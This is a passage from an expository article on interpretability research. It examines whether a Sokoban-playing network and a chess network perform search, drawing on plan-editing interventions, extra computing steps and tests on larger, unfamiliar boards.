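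For the question "What month is six months after August?", such a lens might reveal the total, 14, even if the model writes only "February". It probably wouldn't reveal the waves that produce the total, because no ordinary word corresponds to them. It would then show the two-step program but not the method of addition inside it. An average over many contexts also can't establish that a concept determined the answer in this one. Establishing that requires an intervention in this specific context.

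### What "it searches" has to predict

Calling a computation "search" adds little to a list of measurements unless it helps researchers predict something the measurements don't already show. For these networks, researchers should be able to use the description to predict what happens when they edit the plan or give the network more computing steps or an unfamiliar problem.

If a network plans, an edit to its activations should affect the whole plan coherently. When a researcher blocks one route, the network should find another, whereas a network with a fixed reaction to each position might stop or wander. The Sokoban network mostly behaves like a planner in this respect. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced a poor plan on it and then stopped intervening, it usually formed a better plan and followed it. It also resisted edits that would have pushed a box against a wall where the box could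 never reach its target.

In the graph example, suppose someone removes B from t₁, leaving only R and A. The link R→B is still active, so B returns in t₂, and C appears in t₃ instead of t₂. If a trained model works like the construction, removing B should delay C by exactly one thought. If C still appears in t₂, the model has another way of finding it.

Extra computing steps should help a network that searches, and help most where the search is longest. Giving the Sokoban network six extra steps before its first move raised the share of levels it solves by 4.7%. Bush and colleagues found that the plan in its activations becomes more accurate during such steps, and that the ability to improve the plan this way arises in training at about the same time as the plan.

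Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the network sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level. This slightly reduces its reward but gives it more time to plan. Its plans are worse than usual when a circle begins, and they improve faster than usual during the circle. Forcing the network to wait for six steps removed about three quarters of the early circles.

But the details are evidence against a textbook search. The need for extra steps does not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine. It does increase with the length of the best solution, as one would expect if the network extends paths by a few squares at a time. The path-channel account predicts which levels need extra steps, whereas the claim that the network searches predicts only that extra steps help.

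A single pass through the chess network always has 15 layers, so the network can't add more steps. If it looks ahead by passing information from layer to layer, there should be a limit to how many moves ahead it can look. Longer combinations, however simple, could then be found only by the tree search coded around the network.

Unfamiliar problems are the hardest test, as they were for alignments. A search algorithm written as code works on a board of any size, given enough time. The Sokoban network's output stage accepts only 10 × 10 boards, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with probes that work at any size. Without further training, the network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions, including some with more than four boxes. It had evidently learned something more general than reactions to familiar boards.

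The network also failed in a way that a textbook search would not. On simple but long zigzag levels, it succeeded up to 15 × 15 and failed from 16 × 16, no matter how many extra steps it had. A slow search would have finished eventually. But if a plan consists of activation that spreads from square to square, the activation at the far end of a long path may be too weak to persist. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4 in the later study, the network solved a 40 × 40 level.
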